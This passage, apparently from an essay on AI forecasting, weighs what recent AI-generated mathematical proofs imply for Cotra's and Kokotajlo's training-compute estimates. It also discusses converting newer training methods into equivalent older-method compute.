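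These results are strong evidence against the view that AI would need twelve more orders of magnitude of training compute to do this kind of research. They are weaker evidence about transformative AI, which Cotra's median described. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof and the work needs no laboratory.

The proofs don't settle Kokotajlo's hypothetical, because he assumed 2020 methods, and reasoning models came later. A model built by those methods with 10^35 FLOP might also have proved the Riemann hypothesis, or it might have become superb at predicting text but still been unable to follow a long argument without mistakes.

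If the new methods are converted into the equivalent amount of computing with older methods, Grok 4's training comes to about 10^29 FLOP, nearly six orders of magnitude above GPT-3's. Kokotajlo had suggested 10^29 as an alternative threshold for readers who already agreed about 10^35, so by this conversion AI developers have roughly run the smaller experiment. It has produced remarkable mathematics but, so far, no change on the scale of the industrial revolution. That is compatible with his estimate of 25 percent or more for six orders of magnitude. But researchers measure the value of better algorithms on tasks that both old and new models can do. They have not measured how much extra computing the older methods would have needed to produce a proof that no 2020 model could have begun, or whether any amount would have been enough.
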